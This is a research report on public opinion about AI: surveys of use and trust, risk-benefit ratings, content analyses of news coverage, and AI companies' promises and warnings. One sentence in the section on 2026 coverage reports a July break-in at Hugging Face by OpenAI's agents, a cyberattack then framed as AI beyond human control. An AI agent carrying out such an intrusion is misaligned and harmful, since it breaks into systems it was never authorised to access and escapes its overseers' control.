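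People are more careful about AI when the stakes are high. In the 2024 news survey, people were more comfortable with AI covering arts and lifestyle than politics and international affairs. Some respondents in 2025 wrote that they accept AI answers in search results for ordinary questions but check elsewhere on health or politics. But the stakes do not explain how people rank different kinds of use. Americans accept AI for identifying suspects, where a mistake could put someone in prison, but reject it for matchmaking, where people can ignore bad advice.

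Whether something's value depends on a person having done it may better explain which uses of AI people reject. Pew asked people how they would react if they liked something and then learned that AI was behind it. It found that 71% would think less of a candidate who had used AI to write a speech, 49% would like a painting less, and 38% would like a song less. More people objected to the speech than to the medical treatment, although the treatment matters more to their health. A speech is supposed to tell voters what the candidate thinks, and the value of comfort from a carer or advice about God could likewise depend on it coming from a person. This is an interpretation, since Pew did not ask people why they objected.

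Trust in an AI system probably also depends on who runs it. The Reuters Institute asked whether generative AI would make dealing with various institutions better or worse. Optimists outnumbered pessimists for health care, science and search engines. Pessimists led for news media, government and, by the widest margin, politicians and political parties. People may be applying their existing opinions of these institutions to the institutions' use of AI. Among those who strongly trust the news, 57% believed that journalists regularly check AI's work, compared with 19% of those who strongly distrust it. The maker's name may matter as well. Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot were each trusted by 12%, but more people distrusted Meta AI than trusted it, while the reverse was true of Copilot. This evidence is indirect, because hospitals and political parties use AI for different tasks and the two assistants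 are different products.

The evidence that people prefer AI whose errors are visible is the weakest. Anyone can see by the next day whether a weather forecast was wrong, while a claimant whom a computer has wrongly refused may never find out why. People might reasonably prefer AI whose mistakes they can catch, and they do want to be able to check its decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that AI systems can be faster and more accurate than people but cannot always explain their decisions. Only 8% put accuracy ahead of an explanation, and 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. But that question was about decisions in general, so it does not show that people prefer uses with visible errors. Driverless cars suggest that visible errors can also make people more wary, since their failures are among the easiest to see of any AI's and they worry more people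 than any other use in the table above.

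## How people weigh benefits against risks, and how using AI relates to trusting it

Americans use AI much more than they did a few years ago, yet in Pew's surveys the share who are more excited than concerned about it has halved since 2021. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew worded the question slightly differently the second time. In the 47-country Melbourne study, more people used AI regularly (66%) than were willing to trust it (46%).

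### How many Americans use AI

Estimates of AI use in 2026 differ widely because pollsters count different things. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI at some point, but 23% used it regularly. Rutgers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool by August, up from 50% in November 2024.

In March, 50% of respondents to an Ipsos survey had used AI within the past week (Ipsos, 2026). SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reported 65% in May. Use probably did not grow by 15 points in two months. Part of the gap may come from products such as Gemini and Copilot, which companies build into services that people already use. Ipsos, which ran the March survey with Epoch AI, asked anyone who chose one of these products how they had reached it. That may have excluded people who had merely come across an AI feature.

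In the same polling, the share of US adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The 8% is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 24% used chatbots daily in February. Epoch AI asked people how many days they had used AI in the past week, and some people may call their use daily even if they skip weekends. In October, Epoch AI and Ipsos interviewed 2,015 adults for the first round of a monthly survey. It can't extend the six-day series because the new survey's highest answer is "5 or more days".

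Most of this use is practical. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 10% used them for emotional support. Among employed adults, 38% used them for work. Some people also use AI without seeking it out. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and some workers may use AI because their employers expect it. The share of Americans who never use AI at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

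### Rating AI for risk, benefit and value

Polls that ask whether AI does more good than harm leave respondents to weigh the two themselves. Some researchers instead ask about risk and benefit separately and work out how much each counts toward people's overall judgment. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", and showed each of 1,100 German adults a random 15. People rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and, as a measure of overall value, whether it would be positive or negative if it happened. The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from −100% to +100%, where 0 is neutral.

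On average, people rated the statements as risky (+34.7%), slightly useless (−5.2%) and negative overall (−19.7%). Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive overall rating. Overall ratings ranged from +23.8% for AI improving our health to −66.1% for criminals misusing AI. Because the averages depend on which statements were included, and several describe catastrophes, the averages are a poor measure of opinion about AI as a whole and less informative than the relationship between the ratings.

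In a second paper on the same survey, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used regression, a method that finds the weights with which some ratings best predict another. With the ratings written as decimals, so that 20.9% becomes 0.209, the public's equation is

value = 0.014 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit.

For the statement that AI carries out medical diagnoses, the average risk rating was 0.209 and the average benefit rating was 0.323. The equation predicts a value of 0.014 − 0.504 × 0.209 + 0.710 × 0.323 = 0.138, or 13.8%. People actually rated the value at 16.0%. Across all 71 statements, the equation accounts for 96% of the variation in value, though some predictions are further off. For criminals misusing AI, it predicts −52%, 14 points above the actual rating.

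People give more weight to benefit than to risk when they judge statements about AI. A statement rated 10 points more useful than another is valued about 7 points higher, while one rated 10 points riskier is valued about 5 points lower. But people saw risk in almost every statement. A statement with the average risk rating would need a benefit rating of about 23% to be valued neutrally, and only seven of the 71 scored higher than that. Brauner and colleagues found no sign that risk matters less when the benefit is large. People's estimates of how likely a development was had almost no connection with how much they valued it.

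The equation fits so closely that people may not be weighing benefits against risks. They tended to rate the riskier statements as less useful (a correlation of −0.52), though a powerful technology could be both risky and useful. Psychologists have found the same pattern with other technologies since the 1990s. One explanation is that people have a general feeling about a technology and base every answer on it. All three ratings would then reflect that feeling, and the equation would still fit. Averaging also improves the fit, because about 230 people rated each statement and their individual differences largely cancel out.

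### How AI researchers' ratings differ

Brauner and colleagues put the same statements to 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany. They recruited the researchers through their own contacts and by emailing people who had recently published AI papers.

| Average rating | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12.7% | +25.2% |
| Risk | +34.7% | +19.3% |
| Benefit | −5.2% | +15.3% |
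| Overall value | −19.7% | −4.0% |

Brauner and colleagues argue that the public and the researchers also weigh risk and benefit differently. When they averaged each person's ratings and compared people, benefit counted about twice as much as risk among the public and about three times as much among the researchers. When they compared statements instead, risk had nearly the same weight in both groups (0.504 for the public and 0.483 for the researchers), and the researchers gave benefit only somewhat more weight than the public did (0.795 against 0.710).

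The researchers' equation has an intercept of −0.070, compared with 0.014 in the public's. Applied to the public's average ratings of risk and benefit, the researchers' equation gives a value of −28%, lower than the −20% the public actually gave. The public's equation, applied to the researchers' ratings, gives +3%, higher than their actual −4%. The researchers are therefore more favourable because they expect less risk and more benefit, not because they weigh the two differently.

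The researchers were not more positive about everything.

| In ten years, AI … | Value to the public | Value to AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| makes our society more sustainable | +8.3% | +66.7% |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +16.0% | +60.5% |
| acts according to moral concepts | −13.6% | +46.3% |
| decides on medical treatments | −15.1% | +38.5% |
| supervises our behaviour in public | −21.9% | −51.0% |
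| prefers certain groups of people | −32.5% | −59.4% |
| destroys humanity | −43.4% | −80.8% |
| is misused by criminals | −66.1% | −92.1% |

The researchers were much more negative about surveillance and bias than the public, and they thought it far more likely that AI would favour certain groups. Brauner and colleagues write that the public is more negative about AI destroying humanity, but their own figures show the opposite. Oddly, the public rated AI destroying humanity (−43.4%) as slightly less bad than AI deciding on hiring and dismissals (−45.5%). Some members of the paid panel may have answered carelessly or refused to take the statement seriously. Either would pull the public's averages towards the middle and make the researchers look more discerning than they are.

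Only about 25 researchers rated each statement, so individual figures in their column are rough. The overall direction matches earlier work. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews an American comparison in which graduate students in computing and analytics were more confident and positive about AI than the public. Knowledge could explain the gap, but people who expect good things from AI are also more likely to choose a career in it.

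### What else goes with a favourable view

Palm and colleagues also surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, using an opt-in panel matched to the census. They measured support for AI on seven-point scales and adjusted the results for education, income, party and other traits. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.86 points higher on support for developing AI and 0.65 points higher on belief that its benefits outweigh its risks, but only 0.26 points lower on concern about specific harms. Respondents worried most about faked election clips and phone scams. Other people would commit these harms, so good experiences with a chatbot give little reason to worry less about them.

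The team measured trust in science with one question, about whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. This is closer to optimism about technology than to trust in scientists. Each additional point of optimism was associated with 0.22 points more support for AI. Support was also higher among people who agreed that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate, and lower among those who wanted scientists to understand all the problems before releasing more AI. Both statements mention AI, so these links partly reflect people giving the same opinion twice. Women's support was 0.36 points lower than men's, and support did not differ reliably by party.

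People who trust AI companies more tend to support slowing AI down less, while those who trust government more tend to support it more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found this pattern in the answers of 1,099 Americans in mid-2023. Supporting a slowdown is not quite the same as disliking AI. For each standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) of additional trust in AI companies, support for a slowdown was 0.27 standard deviations lower. The same increase in trust went with 0.37 less support when the trust was in AI technology, and 0.23 more when it was in government. Two of the three questions on government asked whether it has the power to regulate AI, so people may simply back rules that they think would work.

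All three figures fell, to 0.14, 0.18 and 0.16, when the researchers added perceived risk to the model. Perceived risk had the largest weight, at 0.49. The study does not isolate the effect of using AI, because its measure of exposure averages how often people encounter AI systems with how often they see news about AI.

In Germany, what people expect from AI in their own lives predicts their opinion much better than who they are. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed 1,506 telephone interviews from June 2023 with a Bayesian network, a diagram of survey questions joined by arrows. The chance of each answer depends on the answers to the questions that point to it, and software searches for the arrows that best fit the data. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in one answer each other answer accounts for by itself. These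 shares can overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

People's views on whether AI would make everyday life easier accounted for 49.6% of the variation in whether they saw it as a risk, an opportunity or both. Interest in AI accounted for 37.3% and education for 2.4%, while age, sex and voting intention each accounted for less than 1%. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier, an estimated 68% saw it as an opportunity and 15% as a risk, compared with 15% and 66% among those who strongly disagreed. Even so, 23% of the people most confident that AI would make life easier also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable.

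Cremaschi and colleagues treat the expectation that AI will make life easier as something that shapes people's overall view of AI, but their diagram shows the overall view shaping the expectation. Answers collected at a single moment often fit both directions equally well.

In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, age and gender together accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in how people valued AI. Older Germans saw more risk and less benefit than younger ones, whereas in the United States young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effects.

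### Whether use creates trust

Americans who use AI often are much more likely to trust it. In November 2025, NORC asked 1,090 adults how much they trust the information AI provides, and 5% said a lot, 45% somewhat, 31% not much and 19% not at all. Surveys that asked different questions found less trust. In YouGov's February poll, 58% trusted AI not much or not at all, and in Census Bureau data cited in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 14% trusted information from AI.

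NORC also asked whether AI would make American society better or worse over the next 20 years. The table sorts the November answers by how often people use AI in their personal lives.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Trust AI's information some or a lot | Society will be better | Society will be worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
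| Occasionally | 26% | 56% | 30% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 19% | 65% |

Occasional users, the largest group of users, are nearly three times as likely as non-users to trust AI's information, but almost equally likely to think AI will make society worse. People who find a chatbot's answers fairly reliable do not seem reassured about AI's wider effects. Daily users are more hopeful, but nearly a third of them expect AI to make society worse, and a fifth do not much trust the information they get.

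NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. This is plausible, since people may trust a tool more after seeing it work well and then be more willing to use it. But NORC measured trust only once, so its data cannot show which came first. Some trust does not depend on use, because 20% of people who never use AI in their personal lives trust its information.

A third factor, such as education, could also lead people both to use AI and to trust it. Among people with a bachelor's degree, 78% used AI personally and 61% trusted its information. Among those with a high school education or less, the figures were 50% and 41%. Graduates may be more likely to have jobs in which AI is useful and more confident that they can spot its mistakes. The link between use and trust is much weaker across age groups. Adults aged 30 to 44 and those aged 45 to 59 used AI about equally (65% and 66%), but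 42% of the younger group trusted its information, compared with 55% of the older group.

National trends allow a rough check on the idea that using AI makes people hopeful. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. If use alone caused the differences in the table, and each group's answers are held at their November levels, this shift should have raised the share expecting a better society by about five points, from 32% to 37%.

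NORC did not ask the question in April, so no direct comparison is possible. Other polls show no such gain. Quinnipiac University Poll noted in March 2026 that views had grown more negative as use increased, and the Melbourne team found that trust fell while use at work rose in most of the countries it surveyed twice. Either use has a much smaller effect than the table implies, or something else lowered opinion by more than use raised it.

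Researchers could separate these possibilities by surveying the same people before and after they begin using AI, or by giving AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users. None of the surveys in this section did either, so the claim that using AI leads people to trust it more remains a reasonable guess.

### Value to the user and harm to society

USAFacts reports that 42% of respondents to the Census Bureau's June 2025 survey said AI had made them more productive. Such answers show how many people say they benefit, but not how much the benefit is worth to them. Economists can estimate the value of a free or cheap service by asking users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month.

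That price covers only the value to the user. Ana, the invented payroll clerk who relies on a chatbot but expects such software to put many clerks out of work, might want $50 to go without it for a month. Her worry gives her little reason to stop using it, because she would lose the time it saves her and those jobs would be no safer. Users like Ana could therefore ask a high price and still be among the 40% of Americans who expect AI to harm society.

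In the Census survey, for example, 4.5% of respondents, equivalent to about 12 million people, said they had used AI instead of hiring someone. They presumably saved time or money, while people who might have done the work lost the chance to be paid for it.

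## How news coverage has presented AI

The news probably matters more to people's views of AI's effect on society than to their views of how useful it is to them. They can judge from their own use whether a chatbot saves them time, but it is harder to see first-hand what AI does to elections, courts or other people's jobs. In most regions researchers have studied, favourable stories about AI outnumber unfavourable ones, with North America the main exception. Coverage worldwide became much more critical in the summer of 2026, according to a commercial firm that monitors it.

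### How researchers code thousands of stories

The choice of outlets limits what a large content analysis can describe. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, chose 12 large English-language news organizations: four in North America, three in India, three in the Middle East and two in China. They took the articles from Factiva, a news archive. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GDELT, a database of online news, to study six countries. They could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 stories they had listed, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages, so their results describe the news that people can read for free.

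The researchers then search for keywords. Piper and Pearman searched for "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence" in articles published between January 2022 and September 2024, and got 48,201 results. Some had nothing to do with the technology, such as stories about the airline Air India, and many mentioned AI only in passing. A narrower search avoids this problem but misses stories. Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) kept only articles with the term in the headline for *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, a study of six news sites.

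To remove the false hits, Piper and Pearman labelled 100 articles by hand and tested four ways of getting GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort them the same way. The best method was to ask the model for each article's three central topics and keep the article if AI was one of them. This method had an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines precision, the share of kept articles that are really about AI, with recall, the share of articles about AI that are kept. Filtering left 8,924 articles about AI, fewer than one in five of the original results.

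Researchers then code the articles, mostly with one of three tools. One is the topic model, software that groups words that tend to appear in the same articles. The researchers decide what each group is about. Bucchi and colleagues read the 30 most typical words and five typical articles for each topic, then gave it a name such as "AI-driven worker displacement". Ordinary topic models ignore word order, so they treat "AI beats doctors" and "doctors beat AI" as the same. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) instead built topics from lists of numbers that represent what words mean, and applied the method to millions of newspaper articles and social media posts.

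A simple way to measure emotion in news stories is to have software count the words that a list links to feelings such as fear, trust or joy. Bucchi and colleagues used a Spanish list covering eight emotions, and the method made some mistakes. Chilean stories about AI speeding up medical research scored high for anger and disgust, probably because they named diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Researchers can use a language model to ask a question about every article. Piper and Pearman asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral of each story in one sentence, give a few keywords for it, and label the tone positive, neutral or negative. Small changes in a question can alter a model's answers, so they wrote eight versions of the prompt and used one at random for each article.

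Finally, the researchers compare the results with human judgement, but people do not always agree with one another either. Two of the Chilean researchers separately coded 30 headlines for the four parts of Entman's definition of a frame. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.84 on the problem but only 0.68 on the moral judgement and 0.67 on the remedy. Counts are less certain for codes that depend more on interpretation.

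In Piper and Pearman's study, people who checked the keywords for 100 articles rated 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's as at least moderately relevant. This test is lenient, because many different keywords can be relevant to the same article. The two models' rankings of the most common keywords showed low to moderate agreement, scoring 0.32 for the top ten and 0.40 for the top 100, where 1 means identical lists. The published coefficients also imply that, for the same articles, GPT-4o's odds of giving a cautionary moral were about half of Gemini's. The study is therefore better evidence of differences between regions, which appeared with both models, than of how many stories carry a warning.

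### North American stories are more negative, whatever the subject

Piper and Pearman's full set of 12,924 articles includes 4,000 that the filter had rejected as not mainly about AI. They sampled these to see how the same newspapers write about other subjects. The table shows the estimated share of articles with a negative tone.

| Region | Stories about AI | Other stories |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
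| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

In every region, stories about AI were less often negative than other stories. The study's coefficients imply that North American newspapers' AI stories were also less often positive (about 25%, compared with 29% of their other stories) and more often neutral. The ratio of positive to negative stories in these newspapers was about the same for AI as for other subjects. In each of the other regions, more than half of the AI stories were positive.

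North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere. Part of this gap was associated with their generally darker tone, because negative stories were more likely to contain warnings. When Piper and Pearman compared stories of the same tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper. The remaining gap was with India and China, because Middle Eastern newspapers were no less cautious than North American ones after this adjustment.

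The 5.0-point figure may underestimate North American caution about AI itself. A story about a faked video in an election is negative because it describes a danger, so adjusting for tone also removes some real concern about AI. The list of cautionary keywords includes "trust", "safety" and "security", which could also appear in a positive story about a reliable product.

The comparison set is also a problem because Piper and Pearman's published tone prompts asked the models how a story represents AI, and it is unclear how the models applied that question to stories about something else. If the models rated only the passing mentions of AI, the 40.8% does not measure North American news in general. China's sample includes only two newspapers, and the state-run China Daily supplied about two-fifths of its AI stories.

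A 2025 comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues also found that North American news about AI was more negative than news from other regions. That study did not use language models to code the articles, so the agreement is unlikely to result from how one kind of software codes them. Americans are also among the people most worried about AI, but this does not show whether the negative coverage or the worry came first.

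### Coverage since ChatGPT

Newspapers were becoming more critical of AI before ChatGPT. Biały and colleagues describe a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of the New York Times, which found that largely optimistic coverage gave way to more critical reporting by 2016. Piper and Pearman cite a study by Ryazanov and colleagues as evidence that coverage grew more negative after ChatGPT's release. Bucchi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, found that coverage in richer countries was balanced or optimistic until 2023 and then became less positive, while coverage in poorer countries mostly stayed positive.

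Bucchi and colleagues argue that Chile's coverage became more optimistic. They compared 1,466 articles from before and after 1 January 2023. Before that date, two of the three largest topics were laws to control AI and the replacement of workers, and fear was prominent in both. Afterwards, the second and third largest were faster medical advances and a topic they named "Unquestioned AI Progress", which covered benefits without mentioning risks. Stories also more often named universities and organizations that use AI, and less often named large technology companies.

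However, the largest topic after ChatGPT's release, the uncertainties of generative AI, had more sadness and anger and less trust than the other main topics. Its stories included predictions of huge earthquakes that scientists doubted, and bans on ChatGPT by Italy and Samsung. Together with medical advances, it made up 77% of the later stories, so it must account for at least 38% by itself. The largest topic before ChatGPT, AI and human creativity, had high levels of joy. The change in Chile is therefore less clear than the paper's subtitle, "From concern to optimism", suggests.

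An earlier Chilean study by Valderrama and colleagues found no significant change in topics between 2008 and 2023, with industry and economic growth dominating coverage throughout. Bucchi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the samples, because the earlier study covered four outlets and used broader search terms.

Subject matter also affects tone. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) studied 21,773 items about language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024 in news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The items were generally positive and became more so, while general coverage in richer countries became more negative. The risks they mentioned mostly concerned inaccurate information, and they rarely explained that these models generate text rather than look up facts.

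In the North American articles that Piper and Pearman studied, too, stories involving health care, finance and retail were more positive, while those about politics were the most negative. The average tone of coverage can therefore become more negative when newspapers run more stories about politics and fewer about health care, even if reporters treat each subject as they did before.

### The dangers that newspapers stress

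Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and summarize every harm in their six-country collection, then sort the summaries into seven categories. The model matched human coders well, with an F1 score of 0.90. The table shows four of the categories as shares of the stories that reported at least one harm, so they don't show how negative each country's coverage was overall.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
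|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

In all six countries, the rarest category was harm from relying on AI too much or losing control over one's own decisions. It was most common in Britain, where it appeared in 10.8% of these stories. But a harm that gets little coverage can still be a common worry. When the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed UK residents in late 2024, their most common worry about general chatbots was that people would get worse at thinking for themselves.

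American outlets with different politics stress different AI harms. Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Deliberate misuse appeared in 43.1% of the stories about AI harms in right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those in left-wing ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of the right-wing stories and 24.9% of the left-wing ones. But economic and environmental harm appeared in only 25.7% of the right-wing stories, compared with 36.7% of the left-wing and 40.2% of the centre-right ones.

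News stories in the same category often raise opposite complaints. On discrimination, for example, right-wing outlets reported that Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. Both groups worry about biased AI but disagree about whom it harms, so people who agree with a poll question about "bias" may want opposite remedies.

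Evidence is mixed on whether British news outlets' politics affect how they cover AI. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, and a later study of British headlines that found no strong political divide.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries for harms from AI. Of 16,312 stories that reported a harm between January 2022 and October 2024, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% and environmental damage in 1.9%. Right-wing outlets covered existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental damage less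 often (0.7% against 2.4%).

These figures are rough. Two people agreed almost perfectly when they sorted 1,060 harms by hand, but GPT-4o had an F1 score of only 0.60 against their answers. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories, out of 12, in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had marked. This left system failures, among other categories, out of the ranking. Some of the six still had precision in the low to mid sixties, so about a third of the harms that the model put in them belonged elsewhere. The large gap between job losses and extinction is probably real, but a two-point difference between left and right may not be.

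Most newspaper coverage of AI's dangers up to late 2024 was about immediate harms. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes in later press reports, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and finds that some are taking up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking share. A theme's share can fall even as the number of stories about it rises, so a falling share does not necessarily mean that the problem is getting smaller.

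### The fall in positive coverage in 2026

The academic studies above stop at the end of 2024 or earlier. The most detailed figures for later coverage come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies and their public relations staff. CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?* analysed 12,000 articles from 2025, and *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covered 6,006 from the first half of 2026. The firm's third-quarter report on 3,481 articles is available only through CARMA, so the figures for that quarter come from a summary on the trade site Everything-PR, *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026).

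| Share of coverage | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive in tone | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced in tone | 26% | 12% | 32% |
| AI as an opportunity | 72% | 67% | 59% |
| AI as a risk or harm | 28% | 33% | 41% |

The share of coverage presenting AI as a risk or harm rose 5 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026, then another 8 points in the third quarter. In September, fear and concern made up 38% of the emotional signals that CARMA recorded, while excitement made up 32%, the first time fear had led. The firm links the change to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, after which coverage of the cyberattack broadened to the idea of AI beyond human control.

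The balanced category makes the tone figures hard to trust. It fell by more than half and then nearly tripled within a year, which suggests that CARMA may have changed how it classifies articles as balanced. The split between opportunity and risk is the safer measure because it moved steadily in one direction. CARMA lists the number of outlets, countries and articles behind each report, but those counts do not show how it picked the articles. In the first half of 2026 it used about 12 stories from each of its 500 outlets, a small part of what they published about AI. The number of countries also changed, from 37 in 2025 to 45 and then 44.

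CARMA's customers want advice on protecting their reputations, and its reports end with lessons for them. That gives the firm a reason to present each quarter as a turning point, but no obvious reason to make coverage look more hostile or friendly than it is. The regional pattern in its figures agrees with academic work by Sanchis, who found that Asian and Middle Eastern outlets presented AI as a transformative opportunity, while European outlets were more measured and described the risks as more severe.

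*AI, work and the media* (2025), by the commercial firm Medianet, reported that 71% of media coverage of AI in Australia was positive between January and August 2025, while social media conversations were mostly negative. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, Australians were the least likely of 47 nationalities to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Mostly positive coverage evidently did not make Australians hopeful, although their opinion of AI might have been even lower without it.

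### Is the press biased against AI?

The complaint that journalists are hostile to AI is older than ChatGPT. Garvey and Maskal tested it in 2020 by measuring the tone of news stories and found no support. Later figures also make the claim of a general bias against AI hard to defend. CARMA found more stories about opportunity than about risk even in the third quarter of 2026, and most AI stories were positive in the Asian and Middle Eastern newspapers that Piper and Pearman studied.

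The complaint fits North America better, because negative AI stories outnumber positive ones there by about four to three. But if Piper and Pearman's comparison is sound, the same newspapers are just as negative about other subjects, so harsh coverage of an AI company may not mean that the press has singled out AI.

These studies compare AI stories with other stories, but nobody has compared AI stories with the benefits and harms that AI actually produces, which would be the proper test of bias. A newspaper that reported every wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, but few of the correct arrests, would look negative in a content analysis. Whether that is bias or good journalism depends on what people think news is for.

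### Does the press repeat company promises?

Other critics accuse journalists of passing on the industry's promises, and early studies gave this criticism some support. Piper and Pearman note in their review that, before chatbots, stories dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with ethics or regulation. Bucchi and colleagues cite work by Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge describing how, in Canada, journalists, entrepreneurial experts and governments with shared interests could "freeze out" controversy about AI.

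More recent studies of large newspapers find less repetition. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports similar results for the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. Reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but more critical than earlier accounts had assumed. Neither result is strong evidence about local papers or free websites with fewer specialist reporters.

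The American study found that stories in large newspapers were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Reporters who also call an independent researcher are likely to hear about the tool's limits, which may explain the difference. Product launches could produce the same pattern even if the choice of sources had no effect on tone, because they are good news for the company and often leave reporters with nobody else to quote.

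Business leaders are the largest group of commentators in the coverage CARMA tracks. Among the main groups in the first half of 2026, Sanchis counted 30% chief executives, 25% other senior executives, 22% regulators and 14% academics. Unions made up 1%, although more than seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce jobs. The same report's summary puts chief executives at almost half of all voices, which does not match its own chart. Elon Musk of xAI (30%), Sam Altman of OpenAI (28%) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (17%) together received three-quarters of the attention given to the ten most prominent AI executives.

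Coverage that included comments from chief executives was more positive than coverage with comments from any other group. But about 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI also discussed layoffs, and those stories were more often negative (52%) than positive (18%).

Some critics think the industry's message is frightening rather than cheerful. Bode (2026) argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the technology industry persuaded reporters to spend weeks in September 2026 on exaggerated stories about AI killing everyone, at the expense of covering the damage that badly tested AI can already do. This is an opinion piece with no count of stories, and the industry's motive is hard to prove. But Amodei, one of the three most prominent executives, warns of catastrophic risks, so some alarming stories do start with a company. A content analysis that codes only tone would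 count such a story as negative about AI and miss that it repeats what an AI company's chief executive said.

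## What AI companies say about AI, and how far they are believed

Since 2022 the heads of AI companies have promised that the technology will help cure diseases and warned that it could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published a major essay on the benefits and another on the risks. Polls from 2026 found little trust in AI companies or their leaders in the United States or Britain, and critics disagree about whether the warnings are partly to blame for the distrust.

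### Promises

In television commercials, AI companies mostly promise everyday help. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) draws on a study of more than seventy AI commercials from recent years. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, found themes such as efficiency and the power AI gives people who run their own businesses. Other commercials show AI organizing a book club, writing a child's fan letter or helping with a eulogy.

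Serazio argues that advertisers have to make something artificial seem authentic enough for occasions like these. That is difficult, because most Americans told Pew they would think less of a candidate whose speech AI had written, and a eulogy is more personal than a campaign speech.

Company leaders make much larger promises about medicine. In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei admitted that AI companies, including Anthropic, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Fortune, 2026). He also wrote that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive (quoted in Willison, 2026).

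Polls give that last claim little support. Medical research was the only area in Annenberg's survey where the public shared the companies' optimism, though people may still doubt that a cure for cancer is coming soon, or that they could afford it.

### Warnings

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

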